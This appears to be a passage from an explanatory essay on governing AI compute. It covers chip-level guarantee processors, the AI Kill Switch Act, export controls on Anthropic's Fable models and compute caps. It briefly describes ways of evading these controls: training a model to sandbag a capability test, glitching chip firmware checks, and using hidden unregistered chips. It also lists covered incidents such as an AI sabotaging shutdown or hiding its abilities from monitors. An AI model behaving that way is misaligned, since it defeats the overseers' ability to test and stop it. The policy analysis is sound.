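*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the control in the chips themselves. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a second, simpler chip called a *guarantee processor*. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could check how the owner used the chip and, if designed to, block some uses.

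The processors could also exchange authenticated messages and add up their measurements. A developer could then prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. The table lists some proposed uses.

| Purpose | What the processor checks | What it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of training runs | Total calculations across the chips in use | Training beyond the limit |
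| Keep chips out of forbidden places | Approximate distance from trusted landmarks | Any use of a chip that cannot confirm its location |
| Test models during training | The model's score on a standard test | Further training once the score passes a limit |
| Keep safeguards attached to a model | Whether the receiving chip has approval | Use of the model on any other chip |
| License large computations | Whether the owner has a current licence | Large computations after the licence expires |

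Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments could have the power to set the rules. An owner that can change the rules alone can remove a limit as easily as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. If other people have to approve each change, they become custodians.

Petrie and colleagues suggested that a chip could stop working unless its owner regularly installed an approved update, such as every three months. This resembles Parliament's short grants to William III. However, an accidental delay or a political quarrel could shut down a data centre.

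The voting rule affects how often a renewal fails for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose five governments vote on each renewal, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing for such reasons. If all five must agree, the renewal fails about 41 per cent of the time. If three votes are enough, it fails less than 1 per cent of the time, but three governments could then impose rules on the other two.

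The case also has to resist people who try to open it. If the processor only reports how the chip is used, the case just needs to show that someone has tampered with it. A processor that blocks some uses needs stronger protection, because an owner could break in, remove the limit and accept the consequences. The proposed case would therefore erase the chip's secret keys when it detected an attack, and might also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

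### What engineers still have to build

Some of the parts already exist, such as Nvidia chips that can encrypt the work they do. But IFP says researchers have not turned most of the promising verification technologies into working prototypes. Its proposals include hardware for testing and attacking the designs, and then a full data centre whose owner could prove how it used its chips.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the major data centres planned for the second half of the decade. They estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the processors to all leading chip designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for the most advanced work. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the process would finish between the second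 half of 2030 and late 2034.

Other options are faster but less secure. Engineers could replace an existing part, such as the card that connects a chip to the network, but this part might be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip. Manufacturers could also update the firmware, the basic software that operates the chip, so that the chip needed regular permission from a regulator. An attacker with physical access might bypass this requirement by briefly changing the voltage just as the chip checks whether its firmware is genuine.

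Another unsolved problem is how to test a model that may be hiding its abilities. A developer could train its model to do badly on the standard test, and the processor would then allow training to continue. Petrie and colleagues thought the processors might be able to detect such training, but that doing so without exposing the developer's secrets would be very difficult.

Governments would also have to oversee the factories. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie suggested closely examining about one finished device in a thousand. This would catch at least one compromised device about 63 per cent of the time if there were 1,000 of them, but only about 10 per cent of the time if there were 100. Missing a few matters because an attacker might need only one compromised device to steal a model, although illegally training a large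 model would take many.

### Moving to other chips

A developer could also avoid the rules by using chips without the processors. Aarne and Petrie warned that a violator might stockpile older chips or secretly manufacture new ones. They proposed a register of chips, factories and data centres, with intelligence agencies looking for anything missing.

This problem weakens the argument for chips that block forbidden uses. A government determined to break an agreement would train its model on other chips, and a less determined one might comply simply because these chips would reveal a violation. Enforcement in the chip may therefore add little to verification, even though it needs a stronger case and gives someone the power to switch off other people's machines.

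Blocking the use of registered chips would still help if the violator had few others. Suppose a training run takes three months on 100,000 registered chips and the violator has 10,000 hidden ones. The run would take about 30 months on the hidden chips, which would give other governments much longer to find it. Blocking would also stop an actor that did not care about punishment, such as a terrorist group that had obtained some of the registered chips, whereas verification alone would only reveal what the group had done.

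### A government order to shut a model down

Governments can act without waiting for new chips. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown.

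The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing. It covers a system only if the company also offers it to other people and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The secretary could therefore sometimes act before anyone was hurt, but could not forbid a company from starting a project that merely looked dangerous. The bill mentions running a model and giving users access to it, but does not mention stopping a training run.

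Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out the government's order under the bill, and that officials would have no direct access to its servers. They could inspect the company afterwards to check that it had complied. The government could therefore enforce the developer's obligation to comply, but would not control the compute itself.

The penalty for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day. The secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to make the company comply. Without this referral power, a company earning $50 million a day from a model would do better to pay the penalty than to comply.

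A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Speed is useful in an emergency, but a company that had done nothing wrong might lose weeks of business before a judge heard its case.

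The bill may not cover the kind of incident that prompted it, because it excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised this problem on 26 November, when the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the term ended in early January.

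Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop an attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires. This is a reasonable worry about any minimum standard, but a law requiring companies to be able to shut down their models would presumably make few of them less able to do so.

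### Export law and Fable 5

The US government had already forced a model offline without such a law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then its most powerful models, without a licence. The restriction applied wherever the person lived and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not detail the security concern, but it believed officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. After examining a demonstration, Anthropic said the technique had found only minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them too.

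The department partly relaxed the order on 26 June by letting certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls altogether, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic then restored access to Fable 5.

The law firm Mayer Brown called the use of export law unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its code or its *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training). It also treated remote use of a model as an export, which appeared to contradict its earlier advice. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

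The episode shows that the government can stop the sale of a model within hours if the developer obeys. But the order did not take away any of Anthropic's compute, and its terms did not forbid Anthropic's American employees from using the models. The order also came after the company had released the models to the public.

Lieu used the case to argue for his bill. He said the government had improvised with a trade law that gave it no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would let officials start with a smaller step, such as disabling one capability. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

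### Moving compute to safer work

IFP proposed a way to slow dangerous research without leaving chips idle. It was mainly concerned about AI systems that do AI research, because they might improve too fast for people to control. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the ability to slow such research through international agreement.

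Under IFP's proposal, experts would decide which kinds of automated research are too risky and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, defences against AI attacks, or products for customers.

Using a tax to move a company's chips from automated research to serving customers should meet less resistance than a shutdown, because the company can still use its compute. Suppose a block of chips would earn 100 from research and 80 from customers. A tax of just over 20 on the research would persuade the company to switch, while persuading it to turn the chips off would take a tax of more than 100. However, the company could later spend its earnings from customers on more research, and officials would need to check that it had moved the chips.

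IFP did not yet recommend such a slowdown. It wanted the US government's AI testing centre to write guidelines in advance, but did not ask the government or companies to commit to following them. It thought threats of legal action might be enough to enforce limits within the United States. An agreement with other countries would need better verification technology, or intrusive inspections and perhaps the closure of whole data centres.

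### A cap that loosens every year

Governments could also cap the compute developers use for each training run. A fixed cap becomes weaker as researchers find better algorithms, because a developer can train a more capable model with the same number of calculations. *Effective compute* adjusts for this by multiplying the number of calculations by the efficiency of the algorithms.

Suppose a government caps training runs at 100 units of compute and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After one year, a developer could achieve what would have taken 300 units at the start without breaking the cap, and after two years, 900. To offset these gains, the government would have to lower the cap to about 33 units after one year and 11 after two.

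Better algorithms also help developers with few chips. In the earlier example, a violator needed 30 months to train a model on 10,000 hidden chips. If it waited a year for algorithms to become three times as efficient, the run would take 10 months and finish eight months sooner than if the violator had started at once.

The threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act is also weak because it is set in dollars. If the price of computing halved over the same two years, $100 million would buy twice as many calculations and 18 times as much effective training. A company could then develop a much more powerful system without reaching the threshold. The bill partly deals with this by requiring the government to update its definitions every year.

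A strict cap might also slow the improvement in algorithms, since researchers need compute to test their ideas, so the real increase could be less than ninefold. But a government can't easily predict this, and people outside its jurisdiction may discover the better algorithms anyway. The government would have to review the cap often and be willing to tighten it, even though that would take compute away from developers that had obeyed the rules.

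### Wrongful refusal

Any custodian of compute will sometimes stop work that should have gone ahead. Suppose 5 of every 100 training runs are dangerous, and the custodian stops 80 per cent of the dangerous runs and 10 per cent of the safe ones. On average, it blocks 4 dangerous runs and 9.5 safe ones, so about 70 per cent of its refusals are mistakes. This could still be worthwhile if a dangerous run did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A quick appeal would reduce the harm from each mistake.

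The order against Fable 5 may have been such a mistake. It cut off a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The public evidence against the order comes mainly from Anthropic, which was losing business, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported ability to attack computer systems gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but found no precedent for restricting every foreign person in the world.

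Officials with this power could also use it for purposes other than safety. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). A standard that broad could cover trade policy or a model's answers to political questions. A company that needs permission to operate may give in to demands on these subjects even without a formal order.

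The danger is greater if one body controls most of the world's advanced chips. It could favour one developer, extract money from all developers, or cut off another country during a dispute. Aarne and Petrie warned that if one group of countries designed the guarantee processors for another, the designers might hide a flaw that let them restrict the other group's chips. They suggested passing data through two processors, one from each side, so that neither side would have to trust the other's work. But if the processors gave conflicting results, the chip might stop, so each side would gain a way to disable it.

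Custodians would have less power to abuse if the law limited what they could refuse. Petrie and colleagues considered permanently exempting some kinds of work, so that no later rule could block them. Hospitals and small research groups could then keep using their chips during a dispute about large training runs. Emergency orders could also expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed them. The AI Kill Switch Act requires orders to be proportionate but sets no expiry date, so an order could outlast the emergency.
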